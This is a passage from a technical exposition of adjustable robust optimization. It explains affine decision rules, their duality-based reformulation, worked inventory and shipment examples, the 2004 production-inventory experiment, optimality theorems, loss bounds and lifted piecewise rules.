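**Drop the minimum.** A minimum is at most $r$ exactly when some allowed $\lambda$ has a value of at most $r$. One can therefore omit the "min" and let the solver look for a suitable $\lambda$ at the same time as it looks for $x$, $q$ and $Q$:

$$G^\top\lambda = s, \qquad g^\top\lambda \le r, \qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

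The data $\zeta$ no longer appear. Each original constraint is now $L$ equations and one inequality, with one new variable for each inequality that describes $Z$. For 24 demands in intervals, this adds 48 variables per constraint. Listing the corners of $Z$ instead would require 16 million copies of the constraint. To minimize the worst-case cost, we minimize $t$ subject to the constraint "cost at most $t$", which we reformulate in the same way. De Ruiter and colleagues extend the derivation to constraints that are nonlinear but concave in the data, again with finitely many conditions.

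### The towns as a linear program

Take two towns and a late price of $p=1.5$. The needs satisfy $h_1\ge 0$, $h_2\ge 0$ and $h_1+h_2\le 1$. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier of the last inequality and $\mu_1,\mu_2$ those of the first two. The dual conditions are $\lambda-\mu_1 = s_1$, $\lambda-\mu_2=s_2$ and $\lambda\le r$. Since $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ only have to be nonnegative, one can eliminate them. A constraint $s_1h_1+s_2h_2\le r$ then holds for all possible needs exactly when some number $\lambda$ satisfies

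$$\lambda\ge 0, \qquad \lambda\ge s_1, \qquad \lambda\ge s_2, \qquad \lambda\le r.$$

The shipment to town $i$ follows the rule $y_i = q_i + Q_{i1}h_1 + Q_{i2}h_2$. Five constraints involve the needs:

| Constraint | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 gets what it needs | $1-Q_{11}$ | $-Q_{12}$ | $x_1+q_1$ |
| Town 2 gets what it needs | $-Q_{21}$ | $1-Q_{22}$ | $x_2+q_2$ |
| Shipment 1 is not negative | $-Q_{11}$ | $-Q_{12}$ | $q_1$ |
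| Shipment 2 is not negative | $-Q_{21}$ | $-Q_{22}$ | $q_2$ |
| Total cost is at most $t$ | $p(Q_{11}+Q_{21})$ | $p(Q_{12}+Q_{22})$ | $t-x_1-x_2-p(q_1+q_2)$ |

Each row needs its own $\lambda$. The linear program therefore has 14 variables: $t$, two stocks, six coefficients and five multipliers.

The rule $y=h$ sends each town exactly what it needs and keeps no stock, so $x=0$, $q=0$, $Q_{11}=Q_{22}=1$ and $Q_{12}=Q_{21}=0$. In the first four rows $r$ is 0 and no $s$ is positive, so $\lambda=0$ satisfies the conditions. In the last row both values of $s$ are $p$, so the smallest possible $\lambda$ is $p$ and the smallest possible $t$ is $p=1.5$. This matches the $\min(m,p)$ calculated earlier, so no rule of any shape has a lower worst-case cost. A static plan has $Q=0$, so the first two rows contain a 1. This forces $x_1+q_1\ge 1$ and $x_2+q_2\ge 1$, so the cost is at least 2.

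The multiplier in the cost row is the planner's cost per unit of total need. Multiplying $h_1+h_2\le 1$ by 1.5 proves that shipping never costs more than 1.5. With an affine rule, a constraint depends on all the data its decisions use, including data that did not appear in it before, so the links between the uncertain numbers matter.

### Intervals and ellipsoids

If each $\zeta_l$ lies in an interval with midpoint $m_l$ and half-width $w_l$, independently of the others, the worst case needs no duality. Each $\zeta_l$ simply goes to the end of its interval that hurts more, and the constraint becomes

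$$\sum_l m_l s_l + \sum_l w_l |s_l| \le r.$$

To make this linear, one replaces each $|s_l|$ by a new variable $v_l$ with $v_l\ge s_l$ and $v_l\ge -s_l$. Fixing the $v_l$ in advance does not worsen the optimal value, because the data no longer appear in the constraint.

The formula also shows how an affine rule reduces conservatism. Each uncertain number adds a penalty in proportion to $|s_l|$, and $s_l$ contains the rule's coefficients, so a good rule chooses $Q$ to cancel the effect of the data. In the surcharge example, where $a$ lies between 0 and $L$, the rule $y=q+Qa$ turns the two constraints into

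$$(x+Q)\,a \le 1-x-q, \qquad -(x+Q)\,a \le q.$$

With $Q=-x$ the surcharge disappears from both. One can then set $q=0$ and $x=1$, which is the adjustable optimum.

When $Z$ is the ball $\|\zeta\|\le 1$, the worst $\zeta$ points in the same direction as $s$, and the constraint becomes $\|s\| \le r$, where $\|s\|=\sqrt{\sum_l s_l^2}$. This constraint is convex, though not linear, and standard solvers handle it well. Ellipsoids lead to the same form after a change of variables. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had already obtained a convex program of this type for static plans in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. With fixed recourse, the same argument applies to affine rules, because the constraints remain linear in $\zeta$ after the rule is substituted.

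### When the effect of a later decision is uncertain

Fixed recourse matters because of the first step. Suppose again that only a share $w$ of an order arrives intact, so that an order $y$ must satisfy $wy\ge v$ when the need is $v$. An affine rule $y=q+Q_1w+Q_2v$ turns this into

$$qw + Q_1w^2 + Q_2wv \ge v,$$

which contains the products $w^2$ and $wv$. The unknowns $q$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ still enter linearly, but the constraint is now quadratic in the data, and its worst case need not lie at a corner of $Z$. Even checking whether a given rule satisfies such a constraint for all data in a box is intractable in general.

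Treating the products as additional data makes the constraint linear again. The new data vector contains $w$, $v$, $w^2$, $wv$ and $v^2$. But the new uncertainty set has to describe which combinations of these five numbers can occur together, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that this usually makes the problem intractable, even when the original set was simple. This difficulty does not arise with a finite list of scenarios, because one can write the constraint once for each scenario.

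Ellipsoids are another exception. After a change of variables the set is a ball, and a constraint with products has the form $\zeta^\top R\zeta + 2s^\top\zeta \le r$ for all $\|\zeta\|\le 1$, where $R$ is a symmetric matrix, and $R$, $s$ and $r$ are linear in the unknowns. A result known as the S-lemma states that this holds exactly when there is a single number $\lambda\ge 0$ with

$$r - 2s^\top\zeta - \zeta^\top R\zeta \;\ge\; \lambda\,(1-\|\zeta\|^2) \quad \text{for every } \zeta.$$

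One direction is easy to check: inside the ball the right side is never negative, so neither is the left. The other direction is the hard part of the lemma. The inequality no longer restricts $\zeta$ to the ball, and it is equivalent to a condition on one matrix,

$$\begin{pmatrix} r-\lambda & -s^\top \\ -s & \lambda I - R \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

which means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. A linear program with conditions of this kind is a *semidefinite program*. It takes more effort to solve than a linear program of similar size, but efficient methods exist.

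Fixed recourse is required only for decisions that react to the data. If the planner places the risky order in advance, $y$ does not depend on $w$, so $wy$ is linear in $w$ again. In a model with both reliable and unreliable suppliers, the planner can therefore fix the orders to unreliable suppliers now, let the other orders follow affine rules, and still have a linear program. The planner cannot adjust the risky orders later.

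### Letting each decision see only its own data

Non-anticipativity is easy to impose on a rule $y=q+Q\zeta$, because it only requires some coefficients to be zero. For the warehouse with daily orders, over three days, $Q$ has the form

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ Q_{21} & 0 & 0\\ Q_{31} & Q_{32} & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first order is a constant, the second can react to the first day's demand, and the third can react to demand on the first two days. In terms of the information base, decision $j$ follows the rule $q_j + Q_jP_j\zeta$. If sales reports arrive a day late, $Q_{21}$ and $Q_{32}$ become zero as well. Each restriction makes the linear program smaller.

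Limited information does not always raise the worst-case cost. Suppose that both trucks in the two-town example must leave after town 1 has reported its need and before town 2 has. The shipments can depend on $h_1$ only. The rule

$$y_1=h_1, \qquad y_2 = 1-h_1$$

still covers both towns, because town 2 can never need more than town 1 leaves over from the single unit. The total shipment is always exactly one unit, and so the worst-case cost is still 1.5. The planner does lose something when neither town needs anything, since a unit travels to town 2 anyway. If both trucks had to leave before any report, the cost would rise to 2.

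Analysis variables can use all the data, and affine rules are sometimes all they need. Delage and Iancu give the example of a retailer who orders $x$ units, between 0 and 2, at 0.5 each before learning the demand $d$, which also lies between 0 and 2. Every unit left over and every unit short costs 1. The usual linear program measures these with two variables,

$$s^+\ge x-d, \qquad s^-\ge d-x, \qquad s^+,s^-\ge 0,$$

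and minimizes $0.5x+s^++s^-$. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are constants, they must be at least $x$ and $2-x$, and the best plan seems to be to order nothing, at a worst-case cost of 2. The true worst-case cost of ordering one unit is only 1.5, and the affine rules $s^+=1-d/2$ and $s^-=d/2$ are enough to prove it. They satisfy all the constraints, and together with the order they add up to 1.5 for every $d$.

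### The production-inventory experiment of 2004

Ben-Tal and colleagues tried out affine rules on a production problem that other researchers have since used repeatedly. Three factories make one seasonal product and supply a single warehouse. They set their output every two weeks, for 24 periods or 48 weeks. The expected demand in period $t$ is

$$d_t^* = 1000\Big(1+\tfrac12\sin\frac{\pi(t-1)}{12}\Big),$$

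which ranges from 500 units in summer to 1,500 in winter. Production costs follow the same seasonal pattern, and the second and third factories are 1.5 times and twice as expensive as the first. Each factory can make at most 567 units per period and 13,600 in the whole year. The warehouse must always hold at least 500 units and has room for 2,000.

The actual demand in each period can differ from the expected one by up to a fixed percentage, independently of the other periods. The uncertainty set is therefore a box, and the interval formula applies. A factory's output in period $t$ follows the rule

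$$p_i(t) = \pi^0_{i,t} + \sum_{r<t}\pi^r_{i,t}\,d_r,$$

which uses only the demand of earlier periods. This gives 300 coefficients per factory, or 900 in all. The stock needs no rule of its own. It equals the starting stock plus all production so far minus all demand so far, and one can write the storage limits directly in these terms.

De Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog, in *The impact of the existence of multiple adjustable robust solutions*, re-solved the problem and obtained the worst-case costs in this table. The second column is calculated from total expected demand, which is 24,000 units, so a deviation of 2.5% either way gives a range of 1,200 units.

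| Demand may deviate by | Range of total demand | Static cost | Adjustable cost (affine rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1,200 | 35,279 | 35,105 |
| 5% | 2,400 | no feasible plan | 36,389 |
| 10% | 4,800 | no feasible plan | 38,990 |
| 20% | 9,600 | no feasible plan | 44,273 |

The main gain from adjustability in this experiment is that a plan exists at all. At 2.5% the static plan costs only 0.5% more than the adjustable one, and that saving alone would hardly seem to justify using affine rules.

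The second column shows why static plans fail. If production is fixed in advance, any change in total demand changes the year-end stock by the same amount. The stock must stay between 500 and 2,000 units, a range of 1,500, so it can absorb a 1,200-unit range in total demand but not a 2,400-unit range, whatever the factories produce and whatever the budget. By the same calculation, no static plan exists once the deviation exceeds 3.125%. With affine rules, the factories can replace what customers took in earlier periods, so deviations need not accumulate. Even at a deviation of 20%, demand in a single period varies by at most 600 units.

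The factories must still build up some stock before the winter, because at a deviation of 20% demand in the peak period can reach 1,800 units and the three factories together can make only 1,701. At 30%, even a planner who knew in advance that every demand would be at its highest could not meet it. At 20%, such a planner would pay 44,199, as de Ruiter and colleagues calculated in their study of inexact data. No rule can guarantee a lower cost, so the affine rules are within 74 of the best possible worst case.

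### Software

Software can now do the substitution and dualization automatically. RSOME is a Python package for robust optimization, and RSOME's *Joint Production-Inventory* is a worked example that reproduces the 2004 model in a few dozen lines. The user enters the demand intervals, declares production to be an affine rule, and adds a short command for each period that names the past demands the rule may use. The package then builds the linear program and solves it, in the documented run in about one second. For a deviation of 20% it finds a worst-case cost of 44,272.83, which agrees with the recomputed figure in the table. (De Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog used YALMIP, a modelling language for MATLAB, with the commercial solver Gurobi.)

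Anyone who uses this problem to compare methods should check the starting stock. The RSOME example starts with 500 units. Heslenfeld found no value for it in the 2004 paper and assumed 1,250 units (*Optimal "here-and-now" decisions in multi-stage robust optimisation*, bachelor's thesis, Delft, 2021). With the same method and otherwise the same data, the worst-case cost at 20% was 42,569, or 1,704 lower. The choice of solver also matters, because many different affine rules achieve the same worst-case cost, and two solvers may return rules whose costs differ widely when demand is less extreme.

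## When affine rules are optimal and when they fail

In the town example, an affine rule achieved the lowest possible worst-case cost, and in the production problem affine rules came within 0.2% of a cost that no rule can beat. But in the logical puzzle, affine rules gave the same answer for every puzzle, which made the answer worthless. How well affine rules perform depends largely on how many scenarios can be the worst one and whether the same constraints bind in all of them.

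### Uncertainty sets with few corners

Bertsimas and Goyal proved in 2012 that affine rules are optimal for two-stage problems with fixed recourse if only the right-hand side is uncertain and $Z$ is a simplex. A simplex has one more corner than it has dimensions, like a triangle in the plane or the town set.

The proof starts by counting coefficients. With $m$ uncertain numbers, an affine rule for one decision has $m+1$ coefficients, so the planner can choose them to produce any desired response at each of the simplex's $m+1$ corners. The planner chooses them to match the best adjustable plan's responses there. Between the corners, the rule gives a weighted average of these responses, so it still satisfies the linear constraints and costs no more than it does at the worst corner.

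If $Z$ is only close to a simplex, the loss from using affine rules is limited, at least for the covering problems introduced earlier, in which all needs, costs and coefficients are nonnegative. Suppose a simplex $S$ fits inside $Z$, and $S$ enlarged by a factor $\kappa$ contains $Z$. If the best affine plan for $S$ has stock $x$ and rule $q+Qh$, then the plan with stock $\kappa x$ and rule $\kappa q+Qh$ covers every need in $Z$, at no more than $\kappa$ times the adjustable cost. For towns whose needs add up to at most 2 units, with no town needing more than one, $\kappa=2$. The actual loss in this example is zero, because the cheaper of two affine plans, stocking every town or shipping exactly what each needs, attains the adjustable cost $\min(m,2p)$.

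### A single stock with independent disturbances

A box has far more corners than an affine rule has coefficients, so the counting argument does not apply to it. Nevertheless, Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2009), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multi-stage Robust Optimization*, proved that affine rules are optimal for an important class of problems over a box. One number $s_k$, such as the stock in a warehouse, describes the system in period $k$ and changes according to

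$$s_{k+1} = \alpha_k s_k + \beta_k y_k + \gamma_k \zeta_k, \qquad k=1,\dots,T.$$

The starting value $s_1$ and the nonzero multipliers $\alpha_k,\beta_k,\gamma_k$ are known. The theorem has four conditions:

- Each disturbance $\zeta_k$ lies in a known interval, whatever the other disturbances are.
- Each decision $y_k$ has fixed limits, $L_k \le y_k \le U_k$, and may depend on $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_{k-1}$.
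- Decisions have linear costs $c_k y_k$ with $c_k \ge 0$.
- The state has a convex cost $h_k(s_{k+1})$ that grows without limit as the state moves far away in either direction.

Under these conditions, some affine rules

$$y_k = q_{k,0} + \sum_{t<k} q_{k,t}\,\zeta_t$$

achieve the lowest worst-case total cost that any rules can achieve. The theorem has a second part. One can replace each $h_k$ by an affine function of the disturbances that is never below it, and the optimal worst-case cost stays the same. If the $h_k$ are piecewise linear, the planner can therefore find optimal rules with one linear program, whose size grows with the square of the number of periods. Limits on the stock itself do no harm, provided that some plan can meet them.

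The ideal response in each period is to order the maximum when the stock is low, the minimum when it is high, and otherwise enough to reach a target level. This rule is usually not affine. Suppose there is a shortage $\zeta$ between 0 and 2 units, and the planner can then order up to one unit. Each unit still missing costs 1 and each surplus unit costs 3. The ideal order is $\min(\zeta,1)$, with a worst-case cost of 1. The affine rule $\zeta/2$ has the same worst-case cost, while the best fixed order, half a unit, has a worst-case cost of 1.5. But if the shortage is one unit, the affine rule costs 0.5 and the ideal order costs nothing. The theorem guarantees only that affine rules match the worst-case cost of the ideal response.

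Bertsimas and colleagues work forwards from the first period, whereas most proofs about decisions over time work backwards from the last. They first change units so that all the multipliers equal 1. If optimal affine rules are in place up to period $k$, the past affects the future only through two numbers, the cost so far and the current stock. Both are affine functions of $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_k$, so as the disturbances range over their box, the possible pairs fill a polygon in the plane, with cost on the horizontal axis and stock on the vertical axis. The box has $2^k$ corners, but the polygon has at most $2k$. The eventual worst case is the maximum over this polygon of the cost so far plus a convex function of the stock, and at least one corner on the polygon's right-hand side attains it. There are at most $k+1$ such corners, and the next decision's rule has $k+1$ coefficients.

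To choose these coefficients, one first moves each right-hand corner by its ideal response, where an order of $y$ adds $c\,y$ to the cost and $y$ to the stock. Only the moved points on the right-hand side of their convex hull can still produce the worst case. The affine rule copies the ideal response at the corners that lead to these points. Its remaining coefficients place all the edges between two neighbouring copied points on the straight line that joins them. The new polygon then has the same right-hand side as the hull, and so the same worst case. The rule also respects the limits on orders, because all its coefficients except the constant have the same sign. It therefore takes its largest and smallest values at two opposite corners of the box, where it copies a response that is within the limits. A similar construction replaces the convex state cost with an affine one, and the same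 argument then applies to the next period.

In these rules for an inventory, the coefficient of order $k$ on an earlier demand is the share of that demand that the order replaces. For each demand, the shares are never negative and add up to at most 1, so once orders have replaced the demand in full, later orders do not depend on it.

Bertsimas and colleagues also show by example that the conditions matter. Demand over four periods can be anything up to 7, 11, 8 and 44 units respectively. Each unit costs 1 to order, 18.5 if left in surplus and 24 if short. The example meets all the conditions except that it limits the total ordered by the end of period $k$ to $10k$ units. The true optimum, computed from all 16 combinations of extreme demands, is 838.5. The best affine rules cost 873.2, or 4.1% more, and requiring affine state costs as well raises this to 876.1. Because of the cumulative limit,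 the planner has to keep track of the total ordered as well as the stock. The example therefore shows that affine rules can fail when a constraint links decisions of different periods, and also when the state consists of two numbers. The proof breaks down because past demands now affect the problem through three numbers instead of two. A three-dimensional projection of the box of possible demands can have on the order of $k^2$ corners, too many for the $k+1$ coefficients of an affine rule.

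The 2004 production problem has three factories with annual limits, so the theorem does not apply to it either, but affine rules are still nearly optimal.

Iancu, Sharma and Sviridenko extended the theorem in 2013. As Georghiou, Tsoukalas and Wiesemann (2021), in *On the Optimality of Affine Decision Rules in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, summarize the conditions, the corners of the uncertainty set must all be corners of the unit cube, and the cost must be convex and *supermodular* in the uncertain data. Supermodular means that a rise in one uncertain number adds more to the cost when another is already high. For a cost $f$ and two disturbances this says

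$$f(0,1) \le f(0,0) + f(1,1) - f(1,0).$$

The right-hand side is the value at $(0,1)$ of the affine function that agrees with the cost $f$ at the other three corners. This function is therefore at least as large as $f$ at the fourth corner, and by convexity it is at least as large as $f$ everywhere in the square. A convex function of total demand, such as a storage cost, always has this property. One application is a two-level supply chain in which the planner first invests in storage capacity.

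### Rules that are optimal in every scenario

The results so far concern the worst case and depend on the shape of $Z$. Georghiou and colleagues, in a version revised in June 2025, give conditions that do not restrict $Z$ at all. After the planner has fixed $x$ and seen $\zeta$, let the later decisions satisfy lower limits $By \ge r(\zeta)$ and upper limits $Dy \le u(\zeta)$. Affine rules are optimal if the following holds for some optimal $x$:

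- The cost never falls when a component of $y$ rises.
- $r(\zeta)$ is affine in $\zeta$.
- $D$ has no negative entries.
- In every scenario, the same $n$ lower limits imply all the others, where $n$ is the number of later decisions, and the square matrix $B_I$ of their coefficients has an inverse without negative entries.

The optimal rule is then

$$y(\zeta) = B_I^{-1}\, r_I(\zeta),$$

where $r_I$ contains the right-hand sides of the $n$ chosen limits. Any feasible $y$ satisfies $B_I y \ge r_I(\zeta)$. Multiplying by the inverse, which has no negative entries, gives $y \ge y(\zeta)$ in every component. The rule thus picks the smallest feasible decision in each scenario, which is also the cheapest and the least likely to break an upper limit. The condition on the inverse holds, for example, when one could compute the best decisions one after another, each from those before it.

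In the town problem, the shipment to town $i$ must be at least $h_i - x_i$ and at least 0. If the planner keeps no stock, the first limit implies the second, and $y=h$ is the best rule whatever needs can occur together. With half a unit in stock in town $i$, the first limit binds when the need is above one half and the second when it is below. The best response, $\max(h_i-\tfrac12,0)$, has a kink, so no affine rule reproduces it.

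A rule that is optimal in every scenario is also optimal on average, whatever the probabilities. Georghiou and colleagues can therefore apply their result to distributionally robust problems, in which the planner guards against a family of probability distributions. The rule $\zeta/2$ in the shortage example is not optimal in every scenario.

They also show that dropping any one of the four conditions allows problems in which affine rules are not optimal. However, the conditions are not necessary. In one of their examples, all four fail, but there are only two scenarios, $\zeta=-1$ and $\zeta=1$, where the best decisions are 1 and 2. The affine rule $(\zeta+3)/2$ gives both decisions, so it is optimal.

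### Absolute values

A small problem shows how much affine rules can lose. Let $b=(b_1,\dots,b_m)$ be uncertain, with

$$|b_1| + \dots + |b_m| \le 1.$$

After seeing $b$, the planner chooses $y_1,\dots,y_m$ to minimize the cost $y_1+\dots+y_m$, subject to $y_i \ge b_i$ and $y_i \ge -b_i$, or equivalently $y_i \ge |b_i|$. For example, $b_i$ could be the drift of machine $i$ in either direction, with the total drift limited and $y_i$ the cost of correcting it. The best response is $y_i=|b_i|$, so the adjustable worst-case cost is 1.

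Now let $y_i = q_i + \sum_j Q_{ij}b_j$. The scenarios in which $b_i$ is 1 or $-1$ and all other components are 0 require

$$q_i + Q_{ii} \ge 1, \qquad q_i - Q_{ii} \ge 1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $q_i \ge 1$ for every $i$, so every affine rule costs at least $m$ at $b=0$, even though no correction is needed there. The static plan $y_i=1$ also costs $m$, so affine adjustment is no better than no adjustment. With ten machines, the best affine rule costs 10, while the best fully adjustable rule costs 1.

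The set has $2m$ corners, too many for the simplex argument. Each $y_i$ also has two lower limits, and the one that binds depends on the scenario, so the last of the four conditions fails. The scenario $b=0$ is the midpoint of $m$ pairs of opposite corners, so an affine rule has to make all $m$ corrections at once there, as at the centre of the box in the logical puzzle. If each $b_i$ could vary between $-1$ and 1 independently of the others, the adjustable optimum would also be $m$, and the affine rule would be optimal.

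In this problem, splitting each $b_i$ into a positive and a negative part and letting the rule react to each separately eliminates the loss. For other problems, it helps to know how large the loss can become.

### Bounds on the loss

Affine rules lose less in covering problems than in the machine example. Bertsimas and Goyal proved that if $x \ge 0$ is the only restriction on the here-and-now decisions, the affine cost is at most of order $\sqrt m$ times the adjustable cost, where $m$ is the number of needs. Static plans can cost $m$ times as much as adjustable ones. The $\sqrt m$ bound does not apply to the machine example, because covering problems require nonnegative needs and the right-hand sides $b_i$ and $-b_i$ in that example can be negative.

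The bound is tight. El Housni and Goyal, in *Beyond Worst-case* (2017), construct problems that reach it. Either one of $m$ places needs a full unit, or all places but one need $1/\sqrt m$ each. A unit sent to a place covers one unit of need there and, on average, $1/(2\sqrt m)$ of the need in every other place. All costs arise in the second stage. A planner who can respond freely sends one unit in the first case. In the second case, the spillovers allow the planner to send only about $2/m$ units to each place, for a total of about 2. An affine rule has to react in proportion to each need. If it sends about one unit when a single place needs one, it sends about $1/\sqrt m$ units to each place when almost all places need that much, for a total of about $\sqrt m$. No other choice of coefficients avoids a loss of this order.

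Budgeted sets allow a much better guarantee, even if the budget weights the needs differently. El Housni and Goyal proved in their 2018 paper that affine rules then cost at most of order

$$\frac{\log n}{\log\log n}$$

times the adjustable optimum, where $n$ is the number of later decisions. For a million decisions this expression is about 5, compared with 1,000 for the square root of a million, although both bounds leave out a constant factor. The bound holds even with further linear constraints on $x$, such as limits on storage. Feige and colleagues had already shown that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no efficient method can guarantee a ratio of smaller order for these problems. Up to a constant factor, then, affine rules carry the best guarantee that any efficient method can have.

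The proof uses a threshold that depends on the optimal cost to separate inexpensive needs from expensive ones. A proportional rule covers the inexpensive needs, and a fixed plan covers the expensive ones. This approach also gives a faster way to compute good affine rules. With 200 needs and 200 decisions, the full linear program took more than an hour on average, while the threshold method took less than two minutes and stayed within 15% of the best affine cost.

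The guarantee depends on the recourse coefficients being nonnegative. El Housni and Goyal show that the ratio has no upper limit, even for a single budgeted set, if the coefficients may be $-1$, 0 or 1, as when moving a unit takes it from one place and adds it to another. Such matrices appear in standard applications of adjustable optimization, including lot sizing and facility location.

### Why affine rules do well in experiments

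Affine rules usually do far better in experiments than these bounds suggest. In their 2017 paper, El Housni and Goyal generated covering problems with random recourse coefficients, limited the sum of the needs to $\sqrt m$, and solved 20 problems of each size. These are the results for coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

| Needs and decisions | Average ratio of affine to adjustable cost | Largest ratio | Time, adjustable (seconds) | Time, affine (seconds) |
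|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 10.6 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 110.6 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 761.2 | 1.29 |
| 50 | not solved in 3 hours | not solved in 3 hours | over 10,800 | 14.9 |

To compute the exact optimum at all, they left out the here-and-now decisions, so the experiment tests only the quality of the responses.

They also explain why such problems are easy for affine rules. After the planner has fixed $x$ and seen the needs $h$, linear programming duality expresses the cost of the best response as a maximum over prices $\pi$, one for each need:

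$$\max_{\pi} \{\, (h - Ax)^\top \pi : B^\top\pi \le d,\ \pi\ge 0 \,\}.$$

One can then treat the prices as the uncertain data of a second adjustable problem. The second problem has the same optimal cost as the original, and Bertsimas and de Ruiter had shown that the best affine rules also give the same cost in both. The set of possible prices depends on $B$ but not on $Z$.

Suppose that all late decisions have the same unit cost $\bar d$ and that the entries of $B$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. No entry exceeds 1, so all prices that add up to at most $\bar d$ are feasible. If $n$ is large, averaging the $n$ price constraints gives each price a coefficient close to $\tfrac12$, so the prices cannot add up to much more than $2\bar d$. The price set therefore lies between a simplex and roughly twice that simplex, and affine rules lose at most a factor of about 2 for any $Z$. In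 general the factor is the largest possible coefficient divided by the average one, and this bound holds with probability at least $1-1/m$ for large problems.

This explanation applies less well to many practical problems. In real networks, a route or supplier often serves only a few customers, so most coefficients are zero. If each coefficient is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the guaranteed factor is 10. The coefficients in the example with spillovers are also random, but those on the diagonal are much larger than the rest, and the loss is of order $\sqrt m$ with high probability. Good results on problems with independent random coefficients are therefore weak evidence that affine rules will do well on a problem with a pronounced structure.

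### Measuring the loss on one's own problem

To find out how much better than the affine plan another rule could be, one needs a cost below which no rule can go. The simplest method is to pick a finite number of scenarios $\zeta^1,\dots,\zeta^N$ from $Z$ and let the planner respond to each of them separately:

$$\min_{x,\,y^1,\dots,y^N,\,t} \big\{\, t : c^\top x + d^\top y^j \le t,\ \ A(\zeta^j)x + By^j \le b(\zeta^j),\ \ j=1,\dots,N \,\big\}.$$

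Solving the problem for only some of the scenarios gives a lower bound on the adjustable cost, because the planner has fewer scenarios to withstand. Natural scenarios to include are those where the affine plan costs the most or has no slack. In problems with several stages, the decisions must also be non-anticipative. Leaving out this requirement still gives a valid bound, but often a weaker one. The bound for the production problem came from a single scenario.

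Kuhn, Wiesemann and Georghiou (2011), in *Primal and dual linear decision rules in stochastic and robust optimization*, apply affine rules to the dual problem as well, which gives a lower bound without choosing scenarios. The dual has a multiplier for each constraint in each scenario, which penalizes violating that constraint. If the multipliers must be affine in the data, the constraints need to hold only on average, and on average after multiplication by each uncertain number, rather than in every scenario. This is an easier problem for the planner, so its optimal cost is a lower bound on the expected cost of any plan. A plan's expected cost never exceeds its worst-case cost, so the bound from any probability distribution on $Z$ also holds for the robust problem.

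In the machine example, let each of the $2m$ corners be equally likely. Write the constraints as $y_i = b_i + v_i$ and $y_i = -b_i + w_i$ with slacks $v_i, w_i \ge 0$. Multiplying both equations by $b_i$, taking averages and subtracting gives

$$E[w_i b_i] - E[v_i b_i] = 2\,E[b_i^2] = \frac{2}{m}.$$

Since $b_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the left-hand side is at most $E[w_i]+E[v_i]$. Averaging the original equations shows that this sum equals $2E[y_i]$, because $b_i$ is zero on average. Hence $E[y_i] \ge 1/m$, and no plan can guarantee a total below 1. The affine rules guarantee a total of $m$. A planner can stop looking for better rules when the guarantee is close to the lower bound. If the gap is large, as it is here, either the rule or the bound may be poor, and the planner has to improve one of them to find out which.

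*Connecting Extreme-Point Generation and Decision Rules in Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Qi and Yang, 2026) proposes a test, for a given $x$, of whether a decision rule, such as a piecewise affine one, attains the best possible cost in every scenario. With fixed recourse and fixed costs, the set of possible prices is the same in every scenario, and the cost of the best response is the largest of finitely many affine functions of the data, one for each corner of that set. The procedure adds these functions one at a time until their maximum equals the best cost throughout $Z$, then checks whether the rule attains that cost everywhere. In the machine example there are $2^m$ such functions, one for each choice of signs in $\pm b_1 \pm \dots \pm b_m$, or 1,024 for ten machines. The test is stricter than a robust planner needs, since a rule can fail it and still have the best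 possible worst case, as $\zeta/2$ does in the shortage example.

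## Piecewise rules and prepared sets of plans

Affine rules fail in the machine example because the ideal correction $|b_i|$ has a kink at zero. The planner can still use a linear program to find a rule with this kink by giving the rule different input data.

### Splitting the data into parts

Write each drift as $b_i = b_i^+ - b_i^-$, where $b_i^+ = \max(b_i,0)$ and $b_i^- = \max(-b_i,0)$. Treat these $2m$ parts as the uncertain data and let the rule be affine in them. The rule

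$$y_i = b_i^+ + b_i^-$$

equals $|b_i|$, so it satisfies both lower limits, and the total never exceeds 1. The worst-case cost falls from $m$ to 1, the adjustable optimum.

To compute such a rule one needs an uncertainty set for the parts. In the real data, $b_i^+$ and $b_i^-$ are never both positive. But the constraints are linear in the parts, so a rule that satisfies them at every real data point also satisfies them at every weighted average of such points. One can therefore use the set of all these averages,

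$$\Big\{ (b^+,b^-) \ge 0 \;:\; \sum_{i=1}^m (b_i^+ + b_i^-) \le 1 \Big\}.$$

This set has $2m$ dimensions and $2m+1$ corners, so it is a simplex, and rules affine in the parts are optimal here by the theorem for simplices. The substitution and dualization steps stay the same, but each decision has $2m+1$ coefficients instead of $m+1$.

The technique is called *lifting* because it moves the data into a space with more dimensions. Chen and Zhang proposed rules of this kind in 2009 under the name extended affine rules. Their method re-expresses the uncertain data in new variables, for instance by splitting them as above, and then applies an affine rule to the new variables. The split need not be at zero. In the example with a shortage $\zeta$ between 0 and 2 and an order limit of one unit, let $u=\min(\zeta,1)$ and $v=\max(\zeta-1,0)$. The rule $y=u$ orders the ideal amount in every scenario,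 while the affine rule $\zeta/2$ only matched the ideal worst case. The planner has to choose the breakpoints beforehand, because optimizing over them too would make the program nonlinear.

When the uncertain numbers are linked, it can be hard to describe their parts exactly. Suppose the squared needs of 100 towns add up to at most 1, and each need $h_i$ is split at one half into $u_i=\min(h_i,\tfrac12)$ and $v_i=\max(h_i-\tfrac12,0)$. The parts above the threshold, $v_i$, then add up to at most one half. A simpler but looser method describes the possible pairs $(u_i,v_i)$ for each town separately and then applies the limit on the squares to the sums $u_i+v_i$. For a single town, the averages of possible pairs fill the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. This triangle contains $(0.05,\,0.05)$, so the method allows all 100 towns to need 0.1 units with half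 of each need counted as above the threshold, which makes the $v_i$ add up to 5.

Thomä, Walther and Schiffer (2023), in *Designing Tractable Piecewise Affine Policies for Multi-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization*, show that for the covering problems they study, lifting in the form proposed by Georghiou, Wiesemann and Kuhn gives the same worst-case cost as plain affine rules. They tighten the description of the parts to prevent this.

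### Covering the uncertainty set with a simplex

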